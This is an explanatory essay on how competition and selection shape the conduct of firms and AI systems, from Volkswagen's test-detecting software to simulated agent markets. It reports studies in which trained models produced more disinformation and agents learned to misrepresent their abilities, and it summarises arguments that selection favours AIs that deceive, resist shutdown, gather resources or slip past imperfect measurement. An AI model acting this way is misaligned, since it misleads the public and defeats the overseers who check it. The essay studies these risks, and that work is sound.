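To test the model, Aghion and colleagues compared the patents of 7,060 firms in the car industry in 1998–2002 and 2008–2012. They counted patents on electric and hydrogen cars as clean and those on combustion engines as dirty. They measured environmental attitudes from surveys in 25 countries that asked people whether they would accept higher taxes, higher prices or a lower income to protect the environment. For each firm, they weighted the countries by where it had filed patents in the past, as a stand-in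 for where it sold its products. They took a narrow gap between firms' prices and costs as a sign of strong competition. They calculated this gap from businesses outside each firm's narrow line of work so that the firm's own inventions would not distort it.

When competition was average, a one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's exposure to green attitudes was associated with clean patents growing 16% faster than dirty ones. When competition was one standard deviation stronger, the figure was 20%. About two-thirds of the difference between the two figures came from slower growth in dirty patents. Competition on its own had no detectable effect after controlling for fuel prices, environmental policy and differences between sectors and countries.

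Green attitudes and competition also mattered less than the price of fuel. The share of clean patents rose by about 35 percentage points over the decade, and the researchers attribute most of this to a doubling of fuel prices. Changes in attitudes and competition together slightly reduced the clean share, because people in most of the countries became less concerned about the environment. In a forward-looking simulation, a plausible rise in both would add 5.4 percentage points to the clean share, as much as a 17% rise in fuel prices, but nearly all of the increase comes from attitudes. The study measures inventions rather than emissions, and in its model the two can move in opposite directions.

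### Volkswagen's test software

A buyer can easily tell whether a car is electric, but not how much nitrogen oxide (NOx) a diesel car emits. NOx gases help form smog and aggravate lung disease. Removing them costs money and tends to make the engine less efficient, so a manufacturer that removes less can offer a cheaper or livelier car.

Volkswagen installed software that detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory and reduced its emissions during the test. On the road, the same cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. After the scheme became public in 2015, the company agreed to pay $14.7 billion to settle American claims. According to Newsweek, the scandal affected more than 500,000 cars in the United States and nearly 12 million worldwide. Regulators had asked for a low reading in the laboratory, and buyers wanted performance at a good price. The software let Volkswagen supply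 both while its cars made the air dirtier.

Volkswagen's case alone cannot show that competition was to blame. Kejia Hu and Sunil Chopra, who study business operations, used data from roadside sensors that measured the exhaust of 288,350 passing vehicles in Europe between 2000 and 2012. The sensors measured emissions during ordinary driving, so software that detects emissions tests could not lower the readings. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) reports that stronger competition was associated with more misconduct. Carmakers tended to meet the limits on expensive cars, where the profit covered the cost, and on low-powered cars, whose buyers cared less about acceleration.

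Each 1% tightening of standards raised the probability of misconduct by 1.72%, almost twice the effect of both kinds of competition combined. A stricter limit costs more to meet, so a carmaker saves more by cheating, while the penalty for getting caught may be no higher. Chopra advised improving monitoring before tightening the limits further.

*The Effect of Tightening Standards on Automakers' Non-compliance* (Hu, Chopra and Chen, 2021) covers 148,837 vehicles from 42 carmakers and uses a method designed to isolate the effect of each change in the emissions standard, so it gives good evidence that tighter limits caused more violations. The evidence on competition is weaker. A summary of the research by the Vanderbilt Owen Graduate School of Management reports more violations among carmakers whose customers could more easily switch to a competitor, but also among those with less advanced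 emissions technology. A car can exceed the limit on the road because its maker cheated or because its emissions equipment does not work well enough.

### Carmakers that agreed to pollute

Competition may encourage carmakers to pollute, but an agreement between BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen not to compete probably made pollution worse. Large diesel cars can neutralise NOx with a fluid kept in a separate tank, which takes up luggage space. The three companies agreed to limit the size of these tanks, and in 2021 the European Commission found that they had broken competition law.

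Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, calculate that the tanks of exhaust-cleaning fluid in European diesel cars held 16 litres on average, 13 litres less than the cars needed to meet the NOx limit. On the road, diesel cars emitted about three times the permitted amount. Each extra litre of tank would have cost the manufacturer about €42, and buyers were willing to pay €231 to keep the luggage space that a large enough tank would take up. Every company therefore had a reason to fit a small tank even without an agreement.

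The agreement made it safer to break the rules. A company that broke them alone risked a complaint from a law-abiding competitor, and its small tank would have looked suspicious next to larger ones. If all three broke them together, none had a reason to complain, and they would share the damage to their reputations. Germany might also hesitate to punish so much of an industry that employs 11% of its manufacturing workers.

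By one of the study's estimates, the whole industry would have met the limit if the three had not colluded. By another, carmakers would still have broken it, but by less. Across these scenarios, Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that the collusion cost society between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion, after counting the gains to buyers and manufacturers. Competition can thus reduce pollution even if buyers do not care about it, as long as one company's compliance reveals its competitors' violations or makes them easier to detect.

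### Does competition make people behave worse?

*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) argues that competition can spread bad practices even among people who would rather avoid them. In the paper's account, business owners value ethical conduct and spend more on it when their incomes are higher. If a rival saves money through an unethical practice and lowers its prices, the other owners' incomes fall, and they become less willing to pay for ethical conduct. In the valley example, Birch's owner might give up $1 million a year to spare the aquifer if that left a profit of $4 million, but not if it left only $200,000. If competition removes the profit altogether, the owner has to copy the rival or close.

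Shleifer applied the argument to child labour, corruption, high executive pay, the manipulation of company earnings, and commercial activities at universities. In his account of corruption, an official who takes a bribe to reduce a firm's taxes leaves both better off, so neither wants to report it. If the official demands a bribe on top of the taxes, the firm loses and has a reason to complain. An undeserved pass from a New York garage is like the bribe that lowers taxes, because both the driver and the garage benefit.

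Shleifer expected boycotts and moral appeals to work mainly on companies with profits to spare, and regulation to work poorly where enforcement is weak. He still thought competition would probably improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer societies are more willing to pay for ethical behaviour. His article supports both halves of the argument with reasoning and examples but does not measure the size of either effect. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) raise a theoretical objection in *The Morality of Markets*. They find that strong competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge actions by their consequences, though it may lower the standards of non-profits and unusually ethical firms.

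*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) reports 45 online experiments, each designed by a different research team, on whether competing changes how people behave. The organisers randomly assigned 18,123 participants among the experiments. In one experiment, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and earned £0.10 for each. Some could also win a £0.70 bonus by reporting more than a randomly chosen opponent, which gave them an extra reason to lie. In another, people did a dull task, with or without a £10 prize for the best in a group of 25, and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

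On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by about 0.085 standard deviations, which is less than half of what researchers usually call a small effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve, about 53% of the people who competed behaved less morally than the average person who did not.

The results varied between experiments by more than chance would explain. The true effects had a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19, about twice the size of the average effect. If these effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Huber and colleagues calculate that a single experiment of this kind could plausibly give any result from −0.48 to 0.31. The half of the experiments that other teams had rated higher for quality gave no clear evidence of harm when taken alone.

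These results make it unlikely that competition generally corrupts people, but they are only a partial test of Shleifer's argument. In 26 of the 45 experiments, behaving badly could help a participant win, as it can help a firm. The researchers found no clear sign that this made a difference, but they had too few experiments to rule out a difference. The participants were strangers playing for small sums, with no business to lose. In a market, selection can also spread bad conduct without changing anyone's character.

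### What made the difference

The studies of cars disagree about the effect of competition because the conditions were different. The conditions that mattered most were what buyers wanted, what buyers could see, and what regulators measured.

| Market | Did buyers want less pollution? | Could they see the difference? | Did regulators measure the real harm? | Effect of competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
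| New York emissions tests | Most wanted a pass | They saw the test result | No, they relied on garages | More lenient tests |
| Car patents | More in some countries than others | Yes, for electric cars | Not tested in the study | More clean innovation where buyers cared |
| Diesel emissions | Some may have | No | Only in the laboratory | Probably more violations |
| Diesel fluid tanks | They valued luggage space | Not the effect on emissions | Not reliably | Probably less pollution than under collusion |

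Making harm visible helps only if buyers object to it. New York's drivers knew whether their cars had passed, and publishing each garage's pass rate might have sent even more of them to lenient garages. Buyers who do object can do little without information, since someone who wants a clean diesel has to trust the manufacturer's figures.

Accurate measurement matters most when buyers do not care how much a product pollutes or cannot tell. If regulators test cars on the road and the penalties are high enough, a carmaker gains by finding a cheaper way to clean the exhaust. It can gain by just finding a cheaper way to pass the test if regulators test only in the laboratory. Competition increases the pressure to do whichever is more profitable.

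The same problem could arise in the valley where Ash and Birch share an aquifer. Their customers see the price and speed of an AI service but not the water table. If the valley based groundwater charges on inspection-day readings, Ash could switch to electric chillers on those days and pump as usual for the rest of the year. It would appear to use as little water as Birch and still have lower costs. A continuous meter on the well would remove that advantage.

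## How markets change AI systems by selecting among them

Competition can change how a market behaves even if nobody running a firm in it changes their mind. Suppose Ash, whose cheaper cooling uses more groundwater, keeps expanding while Birch shrinks. The valley's AI services will come to use more groundwater even if Birch's owner never thinks about it. The same process can act on AI systems, probably faster than on firms.

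### Selection among firms

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) gives the classic account of this kind of change. In its example, thousands of drivers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be by evening, because drivers on the other roads will run out of petrol, although none of the drivers planned for this. If the stations were on a different road, the traffic would be there instead, even if each driver took the same road as before.

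A firm needs profits to survive, whether it earns them through skill or luck. Alchian used this argument to explain the effect of higher wages. Even if no employer changes its hiring in response, firms that already used more machines and fewer workers have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine. A higher electricity price could lower the average power use of AI services in the same way, even if no operator responded to it.

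Alchian compares imitation to heredity and innovation to mutation. Firms copy whatever successful firms have in common, often without knowing which part mattered. Some copy badly and discover something better by accident.

In Alchian's account, a firm only has to beat its actual rivals, so markets need not find the best way of doing anything. They cannot select a frugal cooling system that nobody has tried, for example. Firms may also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players draw level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. A firm's long survival is therefore weak evidence that its methods are good, unless we know how many firms started out.

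Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that selection among firms helps to justify the assumption that firms maximise profits. Later economists found several ways this argument can fail.

One problem is that unprofitable firms can take a long time to close. If Ash's price cuts left Birch losing $700,000 a year, reserves of $7 million would keep Birch open for ten years, and patient investors could keep it open for longer. In the passage reprinted in *Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of evolutionary ideas about business, Friedman accepted that a firm with the wrong methods can survive on outside resources. Blume and Easley (2007) add in *Market Competition and Selection* that such a firm's future then depends on what happens to its investors, who may also have mistaken expectations.

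Even without outside money, the most efficient firms do not always come to dominate a market. Winter (1964) studied firms that grow by reinvesting their profits in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*. Blume and Easley explain that the most profitable firms come to dominate such a market if prices stay fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. But growing firms change the prices of what they buy and sell, and the new prices may favor a different kind of firm. In some of Blume and Easley's models, inefficient firms drive out efficient ones.

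When profits are uncertain, maximising profit can also make a firm less likely to survive. The economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm which maximises the expected value of its dividends never lets its reserves grow beyond a certain level, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. A more cautious firm may earn its owners less but last longer.

Imperfect copying is a further problem. In *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) describe a firm's abilities as routines that rest largely on unwritten knowledge, so a rival can rarely copy them exactly.

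These limits slow selection in both directions. Patient investors can keep Birch's chillers running while groundwater is free, and Ash's pumps running after the valley starts to charge for it. The limits matter less for the instructions people give AI agents, because text can be copied perfectly and a user can drop a set of instructions that performs badly without closing a business.

### A market for arithmetic

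In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, selection faces almost none of these obstacles. The 20 agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, and differed only in their instructions. The researchers switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent could work through a problem only in its answer.

In each of 25 rounds, all the agents got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents also paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, so they had to be right 80% of the time to break even. At the starting accuracy of 37%, an agent lost an average of 215 units per round and could expect to go bankrupt in about five rounds. In the other market, agents paid one unit per token and no fine for errors, so they had to answer in fewer than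 100 tokens to make a profit. At the start, the average answer took 309 tokens.

When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program removed it and picked one of the five most profitable survivors. The language model then reworded that survivor's instructions for a new agent. The rewording request did not mention the market's rules, and the agents did not know them. The agents also received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds so, like the drivers leaving Chicago, they could not plan for what would let them continue.

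Rewording alone might push instructions in some direction, so Pilgrim and colleagues added a version without selection. It had no payments, and each round the program replaced two randomly chosen agents with reworded copies of other randomly chosen agents. They ran each of the three versions ten times.

| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
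| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents' instructions changed to suit the costs in each market. Where errors cost money, later instructions told agents to double-check their calculations and think out loud, while where tokens cost money, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Selection in the token market was so strong that in eight of the ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. The average agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end, so selection had not finished.

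Accuracy fell because agents that used more tokens were more often right, with a correlation of 0.82, so a market that removed long answers also removed correct ones. Expensive electricity has the same kind of side effect when it leads data centres to evaporate more water.

The experiment gives good evidence that a charge can reduce the use of a resource through selection alone, but only weak evidence that selection increases the use of a free one. In the market that fined errors, tokens were free and longer answers were more accurate, so the theory predicts that token use should rise. It rose by 131 tokens, but it also rose by 73 without selection, probably because rewording tends to make instructions more elaborate. The final averages were 443 tokens with selection and 383 without. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time.

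Ten runs may have been too few to detect a real increase. There is also a limit to how much token use a market like this should encourage, because an agent that is already right 94% of the time can save little in fines by using more tokens.

Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that both fines wrong answers and charges for tokens, which would be closer to real AI services. With a fine of 500 units and a charge of 0.1 units per token, an agent that used 443 tokens and was right 94% of the time would earn about 26 units a round. A silent agent that used 160 tokens and was right 10% of the time would lose 366. A modest charge per token could therefore favour shorter working without favouring wrong answers.

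### Training on what wins

The connection between length and accuracy was well known before the experiment, but other connections, such as one between persuasion and dishonesty, may be harder to foresee. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. They selected among messages, and the training then changed the models themselves.

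For each task, El and Zou took about a thousand real product descriptions, biographies of political candidates or news articles. The model wrote two messages about each one, and an audience of 20 simulated people with different personalities, all played by another language model, said which they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

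Training usually raised the models' win rates by a few percentage points. With the second method, the Llama model's sales pitches beat those of its untrained version in about 56% of contests. Real people chose the trained model's text at almost the same rate, in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou then used GPT-4o, a larger model, to check the messages for problems. The table shows how often GPT-4o found problems before and after training with the second method.

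| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Election disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist election messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media posts encouraging harm | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

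Nine of the ten rates rose. One sales pitch said a watch case was silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and a post about a bombing gave the number of dead as 80 instead of 78. Some of the increases look larger in relative terms. The paper's summary reports that disinformation on social media grew by 188.6%, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, but omits that Llama's rate fell by more than a quarter. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen, whose gain in votes with the same training method was 2.4%.

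El and Zou compared each trained model with its untrained version, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from competition. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would have been a better comparison, since Pilgrim and colleagues found that traits can drift without any selection. Still, rewriting or training systems to win seems to increase deception in other settings too. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 simulation in which agents that revised their own instructions learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

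El and Zou note that the harm from such deception usually falls on the public. Trust fits the definition of a shared resource that deception can damage. Reliable information does not, because reading an accurate article leaves it intact for the next reader. But readers have limited time to check claims and limited willingness to believe them. If some sellers invent product details, buyers grow suspicious of honest sellers as well, and no seller controls that loss of trust or has to make up for it. The experiment did not measure trust, and its simulated audience judged one pair of messages at a time, with no chance to become more suspicious.

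### Users who copy better-paid neighbours

Willis and colleagues tested selection in a game with a shared resource that can run out. Each of 512 simulated users chose one of three inexpensive language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to act either selfishly or for the group. The models had written their strategies in advance, first in words and then as code. The code determined each move, so the researchers could simulate large groups without calling a language model every time.

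In the shared-resource game, n players draw on a stock, such as a forest, for 20 rounds. The stock starts full, with four units for each player. In each round, a restrained player takes 1/(2n) of what is left and an intensive player takes twice as much. The rest grows back according to

next stock = min(R + 2R(1 − R/K), K),

where R is what remains after everyone has taken their share and K is the full stock. If all players show restraint, they take half the stock and it grows back completely. If all of them take the larger amount, even once, nothing remains and the stock never recovers. Players see how many others showed restraint in the last round, but not which ones.

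After every few games, each user could copy the model and attitude of a randomly chosen peer. The copying rule only mildly favoured success. A user with the lowest possible earnings copied one with the highest possible earnings 73% of the time, and the reverse happened 27% of the time. A small chance of random change kept all the options available. Willis and colleagues ran this process 100 times for each group size, with 2,000 rounds of copying in each run, and averaged the last 100 rounds.

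Players earned an average of about 38.6 units in groups of 4 and 9.7 in groups of 64. The worst possible result is 4 units per player, when everyone takes the larger amount at once. The best is 42, when everyone shows restraint for 19 rounds and empties the stock in the last. On a scale from the worst result to the best, the small groups reached 91% and the large groups 15%.

Group size matters partly because each player in a group of n bears only 1/n of the damage they cause, as in the shared database. In a group of 4, the full stock is 16 units and a restrained player takes 2. If one player takes 4 instead, the stock recovers to only 13.5. Even if everyone then shows restraint, that player loses about 0.7 units over the following rounds as the stock grows back. In a group of 64, taking the same extra 2 units reduces the stock from 256 to 254, and the player who took them loses only 0.03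 units.

A user in a group of 4 still gains by taking more if nobody reacts, so this cannot fully explain the high score. Willis and colleagues suggest that chance differences between small groups also helped. If half the users choose the collective attitude, one random group of 4 in 16 will consist entirely of them. Its members do well, and others copy them. The chance of this in a group of 64 is about 1 in 18 billion billion, so restrained users in groups that size almost always share their stock with people who exploit them.

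The choice of model also mattered. In groups of 4, only 56% of users ended up with the collective attitude, but 84% had chosen Gemini, whose strategies preserved the stock in small groups whether or not users had asked for selfishness. In groups of 64, Gemini's collective strategies reached only half of the possible range even without selfish players. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at that size when everyone used them, so these models could share a resource among many users. But copying eliminated most of that restraint, and 81% of users in the large groups ended up with the selfish attitude.

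The pattern held in two other games. When players could contribute to a fund that doubled their money and shared it equally, welfare was 65% in groups of 4 and 4% in groups of 64. When at least half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster, welfare was 57% in groups of 4 and 23% in groups of 64.

### When restraint survives

Other simulations have had more mixed results. As Pilgrim and colleagues recount, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran one of the early ones in 2024, using a game in which agents could give up money to benefit others. The top-earning half of each generation survived and advised the next. Over ten generations, generosity grew among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not grow reliably with Gemini 1.5, and declined with GPT-4o. The study did not test the agents without selection, so the changes may have come partly from how each model rewrote strategies.

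*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) finds that the result depends on whom the agents compete with. In the game it uses, six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. They keep what they have left if the fund reaches 120; otherwise, they lose it all with a known probability. The researchers had five commercial language models play against copies of themselves and against one another, then calculated which model would spread if agents copied those that earned more.

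A model can cause its group to fail and still earn more than the other members. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always paid 2 per round, for an exact fair share of 20. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If five Geminis and one Qwen play this way together, the fund reaches 118, which is 2 short of the target. With a 90% risk of losing everything, each Gemini can then expect to keep 2 units, and the Qwen 2.2.

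If these six agents are the whole population, the others copy the Qwen agent. Huynh and colleagues found that selection in a population of one table favoured Qwen at every risk level they examined. At 90% risk, groups chosen by selection would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups running a randomly picked model. In a population of 30, where agents are spread randomly over many tables, selection favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%. The Qwen agent's 2.2 units are then low compared with the roughly 20 that agents at successful tables keep. Selection switched from Qwen to Gemini in populations as small as seven or eight agents.

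Huynh and colleagues' result is compatible with Willis and colleagues' finding that large groups do worse, because Willis and colleagues changed how many players shared one resource, while Huynh and colleagues kept six players in each group and changed how many agents took part in the copying. Restraint does best when few users share each resource and many separate groups compete. The database model gave a similar result when newcomers could compare firms across several databases.

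The advantage of larger populations has limits. When the risk was 10%, selection favoured Qwen in both populations. The winners also changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the candidate models. Huynh and colleagues mention a separate 2026 experiment with a similar finding about competition between groups. The agents' instructions became uncooperative when individuals competed but stayed cooperative when whole groups competed.

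Restraint can also survive if players know who has treated them badly. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. Four language models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in response to three styles of request, which made 12 combinations. Populations of 12 agents then went through selection until only one attitude was left.

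With equal numbers of each attitude at the start, cooperation was the most common outcome in 10 of the 12 combinations. Aggression won 2% to 27% of the time, below the 33% expected by chance. When 10% of moves went wrong at random, aggression won more often in all 12 combinations, since an accidental betrayal can start a feud. In populations with eight aggressive agents and random errors, aggression won 52% to 77% of the time, compared with 67% expected by chance.

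GPT-5.4 Mini appears in both this study and the one by Willis and colleagues. In two-player games with the simplest request and no errors, its aggressive strategies won only 2% of the time. Yet in groups of 64, selfish instructions to the same model became the most popular choice in two of Willis and colleagues' three games. The games reward different behaviour. A player with one partner can punish cheating by refusing to cooperate, and 1,000 rounds are enough for that to hurt the cheater. Someone who shares a forest with 63 others can retaliate only by cutting more trees, which punishes everyone. Shared aquifers and websites are more like the forest, so the two-player results are weak evidence that restraint will survive there.

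### What the simulations leave out

In all of the games about cooperation, the players suffer the damage they cause, whereas farms and the town bear most of the damage in the valley. Ruining the aquifer would put Ash at a disadvantage against AI firms in other valleys only to the extent that it raised Ash's own costs. Even the results for small groups in these simulations may be too optimistic for resources whose users can pass most of the damage on to outsiders.

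People and institutions, however, could correct problems that went uncorrected in the simulations. Nobody checked the answers in the market that charged for tokens, and Pilgrim and colleagues accept that agents with 10% accuracy would probably fail in a market where someone did. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, the 512 users could tell one another about their earnings but could not agree on a limit or charge for the resource, and their AI players could not communicate during a game. These rules excluded the kinds of solution that Ostrom found among real users. Willis and colleagues also left out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, which would slow the spread of both selfish and restrained systems.

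Winning agents in these simulations are copied or trained further, but they do not build bigger data centres, and investors cannot keep funding a losing agent in the hope of later profits. The experiments are therefore most relevant to how people choose models and instructions, and least relevant to competition between the companies that own the machines.

Small details of a simulation can also affect how language models play. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play 10,000 games of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. They multiplied all the penalties by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the incentives unchanged, but cooperation changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. When no penalty was greater than 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than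 when told to be cooperative. Four of these models were also in the study by Huynh and colleagues, so selection there might have favoured a different model if the players had started with 4,000 units instead of 40.

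## Whether natural selection is a good guide to AI markets

In the simulations, researchers wrote the rules for which agents to copy, but nobody writes such rules for a whole market. Some researchers expect competition to act on AI systems much as natural selection acts on animals. If they are right, overuse of shared resources is part of a larger problem, because competition would favour systems that take whatever helps them multiply.

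### From competition to selfish AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) presents the best-known version of this argument. It starts with companies and armed forces handing more and more work to AI systems because the systems are cheaper and faster than people. Supervisors check the results carefully at first, then less often as months go by without a mistake, and firms that insist on checking fall behind. Instructions also become vaguer. A company that once described each advertisement in detail may end up asking for a new campaign and giving the system access to a bank account.

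The next premise is that AI systems will meet the three requirements for selection. Users will adapt them to different jobs, developers will build on earlier versions or imitate rivals, and some versions will spread faster than others. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example of the same process. Google's Chrome drew users away from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft built a later browser on the technology behind Chrome.

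The most disputed premise is that selection favours selfishness, by which Hendrycks means behaviour that helps something spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene for sparing the cubs would leave fewer copies. Similarly, an AI system whose instructions forbid breaking the law may lose to one that only has to avoid getting caught, because the second can do everything the first can and more. Deceiving people, resisting shutdown and gathering money or computing power could also help a system spread.

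Animals help one another mostly when they are related or can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that either reason will protect people from AI systems that are far more capable and no longer need them. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will be selfish, and that careful developers can't prevent this on their own because less scrupulous developers will build systems that outcompete theirs.

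Hendrycks compares two chess programs as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules that Deep Blue followed when it beat the world champion in 1997. AlphaZero, from the 2010s, learned by playing against itself and would easily beat Deep Blue, but nobody can read its reasoning as they could Deep Blue's rules. The comparison shows that developers will give up transparency for better performance. But AlphaZero only plays board games, and its better performance doesn't show that it is selfish.

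The argument about extra options also has a limit, because an option helps a system only if using it is profitable. If breaking a rule saves $1 million but carries a one-in-ten chance of a $20 million penalty, even a system without scruples does best by obeying. The unscrupulous system wins only where penalties are too low or too unlikely to deter it, as they were when carmakers gained by breaking emissions limits.

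AI systems can damage shared resources without being selfish. Hendrycks compares future AI systems to successful companies that pollute. Such companies need only find that polluting is cheaper; they don't need to deceive anyone or resist control. Someone could therefore reject the whole argument about AI systems that seek power and still expect Ash's cooling system to spread through the valley.

### What the mathematics of selection leaves open

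Hendrycks supports the use of Darwin's logic outside biology with an equation from the geneticist George Price. It applies to any trait, such as the amount of water an AI system uses per thousand answers:

change in the average = Cov(w, z) + average change in copying.

Here z is the trait and w is the number of copies a system leaves, relative to the average. Cov is the covariance of the two, which is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term covers any difference between a system and its copies.

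Suppose half of all systems use 1 litre of water and half use 3, and the market makes 12 copies of the 3-litre kind for every 8 of the 1-litre kind. Average use rises from 2 litres to 2.2. If engineers also cut the water use of each new version by 10%, the average falls to 1.98 litres, even though selection still favours the systems that use more water. The equation is correct in both cases, so we can't use it to predict which will happen.

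In animals, the change that arises between parent and offspring without selection is usually small, and random mutations more often do harm than good. In AI development, this kind of change can be large and deliberate. In the simulation by Pilgrim and colleagues, even rewording instructions changed how many tokens agents used when there was no selection.

### Cowen's objection

Hendrycks made the case without a formal model. The economist Tyler Cowen objected to this in an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* Cowen pointed out that biology and economics have many such models and asked why anyone would reach such extreme conclusions without one. According to the post, Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%.

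Cowen wanted any model to reflect that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least for a while. Few employers look for ruthless assistants, so it is not obvious that ruthless systems would spread. He also wanted it to reflect that people can give AI systems incentives by making rewards depend on results, as they do with employees. If a system stopped doing its job, people would stop investing in it.

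Both points are reasons to expect AI systems to serve their users, but weaker reasons to expect them to benefit anyone else. Ash's owner may be delighted with a system that finds cheaper cooling, and a contract that rewards the system for higher profits would encourage it to pump more groundwater. The contract would protect the aquifer only if the reward also depended on water use, and Ash has little reason to write it that way.

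### An economy of machines that copy themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) presents a formal model of an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and more machines. A fixed supply of electricity powers all the machines. The AI software in each machine decides how to divide its output between the two and installs itself on every new machine it makes. Firms choose how much electricity to give each machine and can unplug it, but they cannot rewrite the software.

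As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and a machine that receives e units produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output. Each unit of output can be either one new machine or one unit of goods. Machines wear out after one period, so each must produce one replacement to keep the number of machines steady.

| Machines | Electricity per machine | Output per machine | Total output | Used for replacements | Left for people |
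| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2 | 2.67 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 0.33 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines, each making one copy of itself and one unit of goods. A competitive market can produce this outcome, with a unit of electricity costing as much as a unit of goods and firms breaking even.

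Suppose a copying error creates a few machines that make 1.1 copies and only 0.9 units of goods. If buyers can read the software, they can refuse to pay anything for these machines. A firm that runs one then gets 0.9 units of goods and some worthless copies but owes a full unit for electricity, so it loses money and switches the machine off. Ely and Szentes prove that prices of this kind keep the economy efficient and stable. If the faulty machines instead sold for as much as the others, the firm would earn 0.9 from goods and 1.1 from copies, the same total of 2 as before, and would have no reason to switch the machine off.

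If buyers cannot tell the machines apart, they all sell at one price, and the faulty line grows by 10% each generation. In 48 generations, it would go from one machine in 10,000 to about one in 100. Machines that devote even more of their output to copies can then outgrow the faulty line. The process ends with 300 machines that make only replacements and nothing for people. Each gets only enough electricity to make one copy, so no variant can grow any faster.

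### Why small faults spread

The main result of Ely and Szentes is that the same disaster follows even when buyers can measure what a machine does, as long as the measurements contain some error, however small.

In the example, suppose buyers read how many copies each machine has made, with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction. Small errors are common, and larger ones become steadily rarer until they disappear at 0.1. A normal machine, which makes one copy, can therefore never give a reading above 1.1. Buyers treat any higher reading as proof of a fault and scrap the copies. If a machine makes d extra copies, its line grows each generation by a factor of

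(1 + d)(1 − q),

where q is the chance that the reading exposes it. With these errors, q = 50d² for small faults.

| Extra copies | Chance of exposure | Growth factor per generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.002 | 0.02% | 1.0018 |

Small faults spread while large ones die out, because halving a fault halves its advantage but cuts the chance of exposure to a quarter. A small enough fault therefore always gains more from copying than it loses through exposure. Once it has spread, buyers treat the new behaviour as normal and the next small fault can follow.

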